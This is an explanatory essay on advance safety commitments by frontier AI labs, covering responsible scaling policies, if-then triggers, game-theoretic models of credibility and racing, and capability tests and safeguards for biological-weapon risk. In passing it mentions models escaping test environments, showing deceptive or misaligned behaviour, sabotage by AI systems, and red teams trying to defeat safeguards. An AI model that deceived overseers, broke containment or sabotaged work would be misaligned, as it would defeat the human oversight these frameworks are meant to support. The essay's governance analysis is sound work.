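# Advance commitments by AI labs: how they work, whether they hold, and how outsiders can press for them

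## What is an advance commitment, and how does it differ from a plan?

An advance commitment is a public statement by an AI lab that it will take a specific action if a specific situation, called the trigger, arises. For example, a lab might say that it will delay any model able to help a novice build a biological weapon until it has certain protections in place.

Labs make most of these statements in safety frameworks, their published policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework.

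A frontier AI lab is a company that develops general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The companies in this group change over time. In July 2023, seven companies made a first set of voluntary pledges to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (listed by the law firm Slaughter and May in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*).

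A few technical terms recur. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and in this field they mostly test whether it can do something dangerous. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. They may also be able to undo its training to refuse harmful requests, as Holden Karnofsky points out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Safeguards are a lab's measures against a model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour, such as filters on user requests and strict limits on who can access the weights.

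### Commitments and their neighbours

Labs make several kinds of statements about the future, and only some are promises. The table compares five kinds, using the release of a model with a dangerous ability as the example. In each case, the lab later releases the model without safeguards.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What the release shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We expect to have safeguards ready before any model of ours can help a novice build a biological weapon." | The lab guessed wrong. |
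| Aspiration | "We aim to have safeguards ready before we release a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon." | The lab fell short. |
| Plan | "We plan to hold back any model that can help a novice build a biological weapon until safeguards are ready." | The lab changed its mind. |
| Current practice | "We hold back any model that can help a novice build a biological weapon until safeguards are ready." | The lab changed its practice. |
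| Advance commitment | "If a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, we will hold it back until safeguards are ready." | The lab broke its word. |

A lab that drops a plan, even a sincere one, has only changed course, but dropping a commitment gives everyone who relied on it grounds for complaint.

Real documents mix the five. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced a pause in some training, OpenAI writes that "we expect" models to do most security work soon, "we aim" to raise an alert within 30 minutes, "we plan" to share more research, and "we now require" stronger isolation for code that models write. None of these is an advance commitment, though a hurried reader could mistake any of them for one. OpenAI was plainer in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it called safety cases (structured, evidence-based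 arguments about risk) "an aspirational north star".

A commitment and a forecast can appear in the same table cell. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits that it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons. A few lines later, it forecasts that it will keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, although it "cannot make guarantees". Anthropic heads the column "our plan as a company" but describes the contents as commitments in a footnote. It is more careful about its roadmap of safety work, which it says contains "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

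Outsiders also blur the distinction between plans and commitments. The Australian government's *Second key update* calls the frameworks that 12 companies published in 2025 "commitments", and warns that outsiders can hardly verify them. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what labs do about safety, says labs should sometimes explain their plans for various situations, and should distinguish doing so from making a binding commitment.

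### The six parts of a commitment

People tend to quote a commitment as a trigger and an action. For example, Anthropic summarized version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Four other parts determine how much such a commitment is worth: a judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred, an escape clause that releases the lab, a rule for changing or withdrawing the commitment, and a consequence for breaking it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers some of the same topics in its entries on halting conditions, accountability and updating.

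Suppose a lab publishes this pledge, which is invented:

> If our tests show that a model can talk a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have tried for thirty days to get that help from it and failed. Our board's safety committee decides what our tests show. We may release the model sooner if a rival has already released one with the same ability without such testing. We will change this pledge only by a vote of the full board, which we will announce ninety days ahead. If we break the pledge, we will withdraw the model and pay $100 million into a public-health fund.

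Without the opening if-clause, the lab would be promising thirty days of outside testing for every model it makes, which is a larger and much more expensive promise. Karnofsky's case for conditional wording relies on this difference. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can accept the same sentence, because the sceptics think it will require little beyond checking whether the condition is met. The condition also needs to be specific. If it said only "if a model is dangerous", the lab could decide afterwards what it had meant.

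If a commitment doesn't say what the lab will do, the lab has promised only to notice something. Google DeepMind's framework had this kind of gap when Karnofsky described it in 2024. It listed dangerous levels of capability and a range of mitigations, but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations to match to which level. However, Google also said it would pause work or add further protocols if a model reached the warning level before mitigations were ready.

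Without the sentence about the safety committee, nobody outside the company would know who reads the test results, and the decision could easily fall to the executives who are also responsible for the launch date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and approve each Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the overall risk from the company's models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

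Deleting the escape clause makes the pledge stricter, at least on paper. But the lab must then wait out the thirty days while a competitor sells the same ability, and its board may prefer to repeal the whole pledge. With the clause, the pledge holds only about as long as the least careful rival shows restraint. An escape clause can also be part of the promised action itself. Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model as needed while it leads the field, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a change in Anthropic's own belief ends the obligation.

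The revision rule is easy to overlook, but without its ninety days' notice the board could drop the pledge on the morning of a launch without breaking it. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, though Anthropic describes some of the changes as clarifications. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

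Finally, without the withdrawal and the $100 million, the lab has still made a promise, but anyone weighing it must guess what would happen if the lab broke it. This is the usual case. Anthropic, for example, commits to investigating staff reports that it has breached its policy, taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and telling its board if a confirmed breach carries a material safety risk. It says that it "may" tell the public. It also commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but it sets no penalty for a breach. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President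 Trump called the pact "morally binding", a phrase that describes a duty but doesn't specify what happens if a company ignores it.

### Three kinds of trigger

A capability trigger is something a model can do that brings a commitment into force. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls commitments with such a trigger if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to do so. A capability threshold is the level of ability that a framework names. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. It does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the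 same design, in which a company sets thresholds and mitigations beforehand and is prepared to pause.

An event trigger is something that happens, such as a theft of weights or a model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI described a rule with this kind of trigger in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they "are expected to pause the activity". OpenAI presents this as its "current implementation", so the rule, though conditional, is a current practice that the company could change without breaking a promise.

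The remaining kind of trigger is a rival's conduct or position, and a commitment that depends on it is competitor-contingent. The oldest well-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its example of a trigger was a project more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and the clause doesn't say who would judge the odds or the rival's values.

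These triggers differ in who can see that they have occurred. A lab runs its own evaluations, so it usually learns of a capability before anyone else. The victims of an incident may make it known. Rivals keep most of their progress and precautions secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitments it has tied to competitors' actions apply. As a partial remedy, AI Lab Watch suggests that a lab that promises to do something if all the others do should also explain what assurance it would accept from them.

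One commitment can combine triggers. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads applies only if the company has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### Precommitment in the strict sense

Philosophers and economists often use "precommitment" for something stronger than a promise. The standard example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he wants to steer for the island, but the ropes prevent him.

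According to the philosopher Bruno Verbeek, the political theorist Jon Elster holds that a person has committed himself only if acting now removes at least one of his later options and adds none. Ulysses meets this test because he removed the option of steering for the Sirens and could only sail past. A lab with a dangerous model can hold it back or release it. After the lab publishes a pledge, it still has both options, so by this test it has not precommitted to anything.

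Most lab commitments, such as published policies, don't remove any of the lab's options. A lab would come closer to doing so if it gave an outside body sole control of a key needed to run the model.

Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, also discusses milder devices, such as attaching a penalty to an option or making it unavailable for a while. A public pledge may create a penalty, since a lab that breaks it can lose the trust of staff, customers and officials. The ninety days' notice in the invented pledge would make an option temporarily unavailable, provided the board could not waive the notice. Game theory addresses how far such penalties can make a promise believable.

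### Chronology, 2018 to December 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI's charter
- 21 July 2023: first White House voluntary commitments, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*
- September 2023: second White House list of voluntary commitments
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- December 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework
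- May 2024: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit
- 15 October 2024: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris, and OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025)
- April 2025: Preparedness Framework, version 2
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0
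- 26 April 2026: Sam Altman's *Our principles* (2026), for OpenAI
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026)
- 8 July 2026: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI's announcement of a training pause
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases
- 29 September 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*

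## Why would a lab bind itself, and when is its promise believable?

A lab doesn't need to promise anything in advance to delay a dangerous model when one appears. A promise rules out some of the lab's later choices, or at least makes them harder to make, so the lab needs a reason to commit itself. The usual reason is that other people act now on what they expect the lab to do later.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling used the sale of a house to show how a buyer can profit by making one of his own options worse. The seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $19,000, he would now gain $1,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller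 can see that the buyer will refuse, and settles for $16,000.

A binding promise can leave both sides better off. Schelling's example is the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the legal privileges of corporations. No company wants a lawsuit, but few people would lend to a company that they couldn't take to court. A lab needs similar trust when it cites its promise to hold back a dangerous model as a reason for engineers to join it or for officials to leave it alone.

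### When the trigger arrives

Elster says people bind themselves against passion, changes in preferences, and time inconsistency. All three can affect a lab. Its leaders may get carried away by a launch, or new executives may care less about safety than the founders did. Time inconsistency is harder to guard against because nobody's values have to change. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

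*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain most if everyone could copy it.

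Kydland and Prescott's policymakers are intelligent and consider the whole future each time they decide. But by the time they make a later decision, people have already acted on their expectations of it, so the policymakers ignore the effect of those expectations. Deciding case by case does no harm if expectations about the later decision don't influence what people do now, or if what people do now doesn't matter to the policymakers. The committee that awarded the two men the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics called this their paper's key insight.

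The same thing can happen to a lab. Suppose a lab has promised to delay any model that crosses a certain threshold, and one now does. By delaying, the lab would lose 100 through lost sales and falling behind competitors. (The figures are invented, and the units don't matter.) The lab also cares about the harm the delay would prevent, and values preventing it at 60. Releasing the model would therefore leave the lab 40 better off than delaying, so it will keep its promise only if it expects to lose at least 40 by breaking it.

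A lab might make such a promise to gain trust. Suppose that if people believe the promise, their trust is worth 70 to the lab in recruits, customers and patient regulators, and that all of this arrives before the trigger does. A lab that makes the promise and keeps it ends up with 70 + 60 − 100 = 30, which is better than the 0 it would get by making no promise and releasing the model. But once it has the 70, breaking the promise and releasing the model would leave it with 70 instead of 30. People who see this will not believe the promise, so the lab gets 0 when it could have had 30. A penalty of 40 or more for breaking the promise solves the problem, and if it works, the lab never incurs it.

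According to Verbeek, Elster recommends commitment devices because he doubts that people can choose against their own preferences. On that view, a sincere resolution to hold back will not by itself stop a lab once it prefers to release. But if the lab's leaders would hate to break their word, their discomfort counts towards the 40, because the penalty need not be a fine.

So far the example assumes that everyone learns of a breach. If outsiders notice one with probability *q*, and the penalty is *P*, the lab expects to lose only *q* × *P*, so it keeps its word if *P* is at least 40/*q*. The penalty has to be 80 if half of breaches are detected, and 400 if only one in ten is. Schelling argued that pledging a reputation works only if the audience can see both the pledge and the outcome. A lab that publishes its policy but not its test results lets outsiders see the pledge but not the outcome.

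The lab may also lose less by changing the policy than by breaking it. Suppose revising it would bring criticism and awkward meetings that amount to a loss of 15. Then even an enormous penalty for breach makes no difference, because the lab will accept that loss, rewrite the policy and release the model without breaking any rule. It delays only if breach and revision would each mean a loss of at least 40.

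Kydland and Prescott proposed making economic rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules that took effect only after two years. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that deviations would be obvious. Notice periods can work for labs too. The invented pledge quoted earlier required thirty days of outside testing and ninety days' notice of any change. If the model would pass the tests, repealing the requirement would take longer than meeting it.

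Schelling pointed out that someone can also escape a penalty by bargaining with whoever would receive it. Suppose the lab must pay 50 to a charity if it releases early. The charity gets nothing if the lab keeps its word, so it may accept 10 to waive its claim. The lab then releases the model and comes out 30 ahead. Schelling suggested making such bets with so many people that renegotiating with all of them would be too expensive. He also imagined institutions that would specialise in holding such claims and would need a reputation for never renegotiating to succeed.

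Wording also matters because, in Schelling's account, someone who wants to escape a commitment looks for a reinterpretation that makes the escape look like compliance. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid announced that countries with sound policies would get more money and others less. Because it had not set the base amounts, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so the plan was not very believable. A lab's promise of "appropriate" safeguards is hard to check in the same way. Schelling suggests tying the commitment to something visible, even if it is a little arbitrary, just as a law might punish people for carrying weapons because their intentions are hard to see. A lab could use a score on a named test, although this would sometimes delay a harmless model that scores well.

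Schelling observed that people can stake their reputation only if they will have later dealings in which it matters. A lab that thinks it is about to build a decisive technology may expect to need less goodwill afterwards, so damage to its reputation would matter less to it just as the temptation to break its promise grew.

A lab is also a group of people with different interests. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) reconsidered his earlier view of constitutions as a form of self-binding. His friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, had told him that politicians only try to tie other people's hands, not their own. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Similarly, a lab's founders may write a pledge to restrain their successors, or colleagues who want to release sooner. In that case, the penalty for a breach has to fall on whoever will make the decision.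 A chief executive who expects the board to dismiss them for breaking the policy may keep it even if the company would profit from the breach.

### When a rival is racing

A lab may be willing to delay but still proceed because it expects a rival to go ahead. The table shows a simple version of this situation, with the lab's payoff first and the rival's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
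|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, the lab gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back.

If the lab makes an unconditional and completely binding promise to hold back, the rival gets 4 for holding back and 5 for racing, so it races. The lab then gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have had without a promise. Here a believable promise does more harm than an unbelievable one, because it assures the rival that the lab won't race.

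A binding promise of the form "I hold back if you do, and otherwise I race" instead makes holding back the rival's best reply. The rival gets 4 if it holds back, but only 2 if it races, because the lab then races too. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure and concluded that at least one side must be able to commit itself to restraint, so that the other can safely move first. The lab only needs to bind itself to the first half of the promise, since it would already rather race than hold back alone. Once the rival has held back, however, the lab could gain 1 by racing, so the penalty for doing so must be at least 1.

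This assumes that the lab can tell what the rival is doing. Let *d* be the probability that the lab detects the rival's racing in time to respond. A rival that races then gets 2 with probability *d* and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 3*d*. Holding back gives it 4. The rival therefore gains nothing by racing if 4 ≥ 5 − 3*d*, which means *d* must be at least one third. Late detection doesn't count toward *d*, because if the lab learns of a secret training project only when the rival releases the finished model, the rival has already collected its 5.

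One third is encouragingly low, but the figure depends on several assumptions. There are only two companies, and each makes a single choice. Both know the payoffs and care only about the average outcome. The rival knows that the promise is binding. The lab loses nothing by starting to race late, and it never mistakes the rival's restraint for racing.

To relax the last assumption, suppose that when the rival is holding back, the lab wrongly concludes with probability *f* that the rival is racing, and so races itself. The rival gets 0 in those cases, so holding back is worth only 4 × (1 − *f*) to it on average. The required detection probability rises to (1 + 4*f*)/3. The lab must detect nearly half of all real racing if *f* is 0.1, and all of it if *f* is 0.5.

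A third company creates a different problem, since it can race while the other two hold back. For measures that would be costly and ineffective for one lab to take alone, AI Lab Watch recommends promises that apply only if every other frontier lab agrees to do the same. This condition protects each lab from holding back alone, but if one lab refuses, all the others are released too. Anthropic now lists its commitments related to competitors in an appendix to its policy.

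Repeated choices can make cooperation easier. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks a million. If they divide the gift into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to keep the other's trust. Labs could in principle do the same by holding back for a month at a time and checking each other's compliance before each extension.

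The payoffs are open to dispute, since some people think that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner. If racing alone were worth 3 to the rival instead of 5, the rival would prefer to hold back whenever it was sure that the lab would. An unconditional promise would then work well, because the rival would need only reassurance. Much of the disagreement about whether one lab's restraint helps or backfires is about the size of this payoff, and the estimate that matters is the rival's own.

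How much the lab fears a race also matters. Suppose a race is worth −1 to the lab, less than the 0 it gets by holding back alone. A rival that knows this will not believe the lab's threat to race. Schelling considered this variant too, and found that the conditional commitment must then be "both a promise and a threat". The lab would have to bind itself to race if its rival does, even though it considers a race worse than losing. For a company founded on worries about AI risk, this is an uncomfortable way to get others to hold back.

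### Planning, credit and agreement

Advocates also argue that commitments help labs plan, a benefit that has little to do with temptation or rivals. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), emphasises this. If a lab expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years and has promised to have safeguards by then, it can work out how many people it needs and when. The promise also gives the people who design evaluations something definite to measure, namely how close a model is to the threshold. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several teams, including security and red teaming (staff who attack a system to find its flaws), had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time.

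The argument for promising rather than just planning is that a deadline with consequences gets staff and money that an intention alone would not. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries about what a lab loses without "the forcing function of having to stop". Anthropic's hiring is consistent with this, but we can't tell from it how much the company would have hired for a plan it was free to drop.

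AI Lab Watch adds that announcing a good action draws attention to it, makes the lab more likely to follow through, earns it credit, and encourages other labs to copy it. Karnofsky hopes that copying will lead to a "race to the top". If labs can release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they will compete on safeguards. But this depends on most serious competitors accepting the condition. A lab that accepts it alone gets 0, like the lab that held back unconditionally.

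Conditional wording can also unite people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, but the worried side gives up more than the sceptics do. It may accept continued development now in exchange for a pause later, and it loses out if the pause never comes. The promise's credibility therefore matters most to people who expect the trigger soon.

Karnofsky also sees voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation. Labs try out thresholds and tests, learn which are practical, and give lawmakers something to copy. A commitment can serve this purpose even if the lab later revises it. He said in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that regulators should eventually be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves.

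### The cost of rigidity

The main argument against binding is that labs know too little about the future to choose their promises well. Karnofsky conceded in the primer that current tests and safeguards could look misguided after a year or two, and that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of. He also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. By 2026 he was working at Anthropic, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) he defended the company's move away from "hard commitments", arguing in part that the old ones had created bad incentives.

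In the earlier example, suppose the model that crosses the threshold turns out to be harmless. Delay still costs the lab 100 but now prevents nothing. If the penalty for breach is 500, the lab will delay anyway and waste 100. If the penalty is 50, it will release the model and pay. A moderate penalty therefore lets the lab avoid a pointless delay if it misjudged the danger. But it also lets the lab release a dangerous model for profit. If the lab still values the delay at 60, but a booming market has raised the cost of delaying to 300, it will release the model and pay the 50.

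A promise that a lab regrets may still have been worth making. The lab valued the delay at 60, but most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people, and the same delay might be worth thousands to them.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the crew should know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one demanding his release. Ulysses would struggle in exactly the same way whether the Sirens had enchanted him or he had seen a rock ahead, although people usually assume that the earlier Ulysses is the wise one. Outsiders face the same problem as the crew when a lab's leaders say that circumstances have changed and the old rule no longer makes sense. A judge who knows the facts but has no stake in the launch would help.

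Ignorance can be a reason to follow rules. Kydland and Prescott thought that until economists had a tested theory of booms and recessions, governments should follow simple policies such as constant tax rates, because clever intervention could make matters worse. That advice assumes the simple policy is fairly safe, and people disagree about whether holding back a model is. A lab's critics see delay as the cautious default, but its defenders fear that it lets somebody more reckless take the lead.

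A lab can limit the damage from bad guesses. Karnofsky notes that many threats call for the same protection, such as strong security for model weights, so a lab can commit to that without knowing which threat will arise. It can also restrict a promise to situations it understands well, or write an emergency exception and name someone outside the company to decide when the exception applies.

Critics reply that flexibility can easily leave a promise with no force. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another answered that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. Both can be right, because a lab may have good reasons to keep its policy easy to change, but then it shouldn't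 expect the trust that goes with a promise. In the example, it can't ask for the 70 while keeping the cost of revision at 15.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a lab may be right to abandon a bad promise, but thinks it should still face consequences for having made it. Otherwise every lab that wants to break a promise will say it was a mistake, and outsiders will rarely be able to disprove this. Mowshowitz also argues that a lab whose restraint depends on what its rivals do should say so at the start. The condition weakens the promise, but makes the lab less likely to have to break it.

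### Promises a lab would have made years ago

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum essay, proposes that people counter gradually slipping standards by imagining what commitments they would have written a few years ago and honouring them now. Its imagined list from 2020 calls for a pause if an AI shows apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or has some degree of agentic capability (the ability to pursue a goal through many steps on its own). According to the essay, AI models have since done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should stop development until AI safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have fully put them in place.

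The essay argues that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, rather than wait until it definitely is. This argument doesn't depend on whether each condition has strictly been met. A commenter added that the method might help with the "boiling frog" problem, in which each small change seems acceptable and nobody reacts to the cumulative change.

The exercise is a useful check on drifting standards. If something would have alarmed a lab's staff in 2020 and no longer does, they should be able to explain why. Learning that it is less dangerous than they thought would be a good reason to carry on, but they may just have got used to it.

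The proposal is much weaker as a commitment. Nobody made these promises, so nobody relied on them, and a lab that ignores them faces no penalty. People who write a 2020 list today also know what has happened since, and can pick conditions they know AI has met. Someone who opposed a pause could just as easily imagine a list that today's models have not triggered. The condition for resuming work is also vague, because the essay doesn't say which researchers must agree, or how many.

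We have less need to imagine the years since September 2023, because anyone can compare Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy with what the company does now.

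## How does a commitment triggered by a dangerous capability work?

Most of what Anthropic promised in September 2023 depended on what its future models would be able to do. For such a promise to work, a lab has to define a dangerous ability, test for it, leave a margin for error, build safeguards, and wait if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky goes through these steps in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote his own example of a commitment to avoid the commercial and legal concerns that shape company documents.

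The example is a model that could replace a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer of them want to. Karnofsky thinks an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. A model with the same knowledge could coach anyone with access to it. He adds that even expert advice might not help if governments restricted key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, tightly enough.

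### Choosing the trigger

Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire. A model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and probably a college education, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. He doesn't set a threshold for the damage, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

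The details of a trigger determine which models the commitment covers. Anthropic now has two triggers for chemical and biological weapons, which differ mainly in whom the model helps. One applies to a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. The other applies to a model that lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs develop a new kind of weapon without the help it would otherwise need from one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

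"Otherwise" means in a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. Without a fixed date, a lab could compare each new model with the previous one, find that it adds only a little to what people could already do, and conclude every time that nothing important had changed.

### From an ideal experiment to a cheap test

The most direct test for the ability in Karnofsky's example would be to recruit determined novices, give them basic equipment, textbooks, a search engine and the model, and tell them to make and release a weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. If the first group succeeded fairly often and did better than the second, the model would have the ability. Nobody can run this experiment, because each success would release a dangerous weapon.

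A lab could approximate it by having volunteers practise the hardest steps on something harmless, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people, though this would still be expensive and slow.

A human expert can also stand in for a future model. Some volunteers consult the expert over Slack, and others work alone. The experiment shows which steps are hardest and when advice helps most, though it doesn't measure any existing model. Researchers can then turn the conversations into quick tests. For example, if a volunteer sent a photo of a project that was going wrong, the researchers can give a model the same photo and see whether it diagnoses the problem as well as the expert did. The experiment also tests the theory behind the commitment, because a model that imitates the expert is less worrying if novices do no better with the expert's help.

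The tests that are easiest to run, which were the most common when Karnofsky wrote in 2024, consist of questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is easier than coaching a novice through a whole project, so a model that does badly probably lacks the dangerous ability. If a model does well, it may or may not have the ability, and the lab has to run a harder test or act as if the trigger had occurred. These tests therefore become less useful for ruling out danger as models improve.

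Test results can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, so a lab needs skilled people who try hard to get the best performance out of it. It may also do well because it memorised similar problems during training, so test designers try to keep their questions and answers off the public web.

### The safety buffer

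A lab that waits for proof of a dangerous ability may discover the ability only after the model has it. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near.

Anthropic once set its buffer at a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The company tested its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. If tests showed that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times the effective compute, the company could use four times as much before testing again and still have a factor of 1.5 to spare.

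Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. It asked its staff for informal estimates of future improvement instead. A larger buffer makes a lab less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to impose safeguards on a harmless one.

### Safeguards and delay

Karnofsky defines the safeguards by what they must achieve. They must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting weapons advice from the model, and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the weights.

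To meet the first requirement, a lab can train the model to refuse, use another AI to monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Removal is difficult because the lab may not find all the relevant training data, and retraining a model after missing some is very expensive. A red team then tries to defeat the methods the lab chose, and the lab counts them as sufficient only if the team fails. This check depends on the red team's skill, since an unskilled team will approve weak safeguards.

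Security for the weights is harder to specify, because it consists of many practices and a weakness in one can undermine the rest. The research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the protection needed against different kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on them in their frameworks.

If a lab can't meet both requirements, it must not deploy the model or even store it. Since a lab can't train a model without storing its weights, in practice it has to pause development when it sees warning signs, before the dangerous model exists.

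If a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky therefore considers a separate commitment never to release a model openly if it reaches the tripwire. He does not settle whether this would be wise in each case, because open models have large benefits. Some risks may justify restrictions on a company's own service without justifying a ban on open release.

### What Karnofsky conceded

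Karnofsky doubts that anyone can ever completely rule out a dangerous ability. Tests can miss one, and people may find ways to get more out of a model years after its release. He accepts that the framework may never be cautious enough for those who think the risks are huge and imminent. It is also hard to show that a particular risk outweighs the benefits a lab would give up to avoid it.

He also warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be mature enough to contain them. Labs that keep their promises may also lose ground to reckless ones, and he proposed escape clauses to handle this. Any attempt to prepare for models that don't yet exist faces these problems. But they weaken the claim that sceptics and worried people can easily accept the same commitment, because the two groups will disagree about how much evidence is needed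 to show that a model has reached the trigger.

### Five companies' frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Companies revise these texts often, so the 2025 entries may not match the latest wording.

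| Company | What triggers action | Action set out beforehand | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; possible sabotage by AI systems; automated research | A list of company measures for each trigger, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Only in situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Required results and examples of safeguards; leadership decides what is sufficient | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has set a standard for them |
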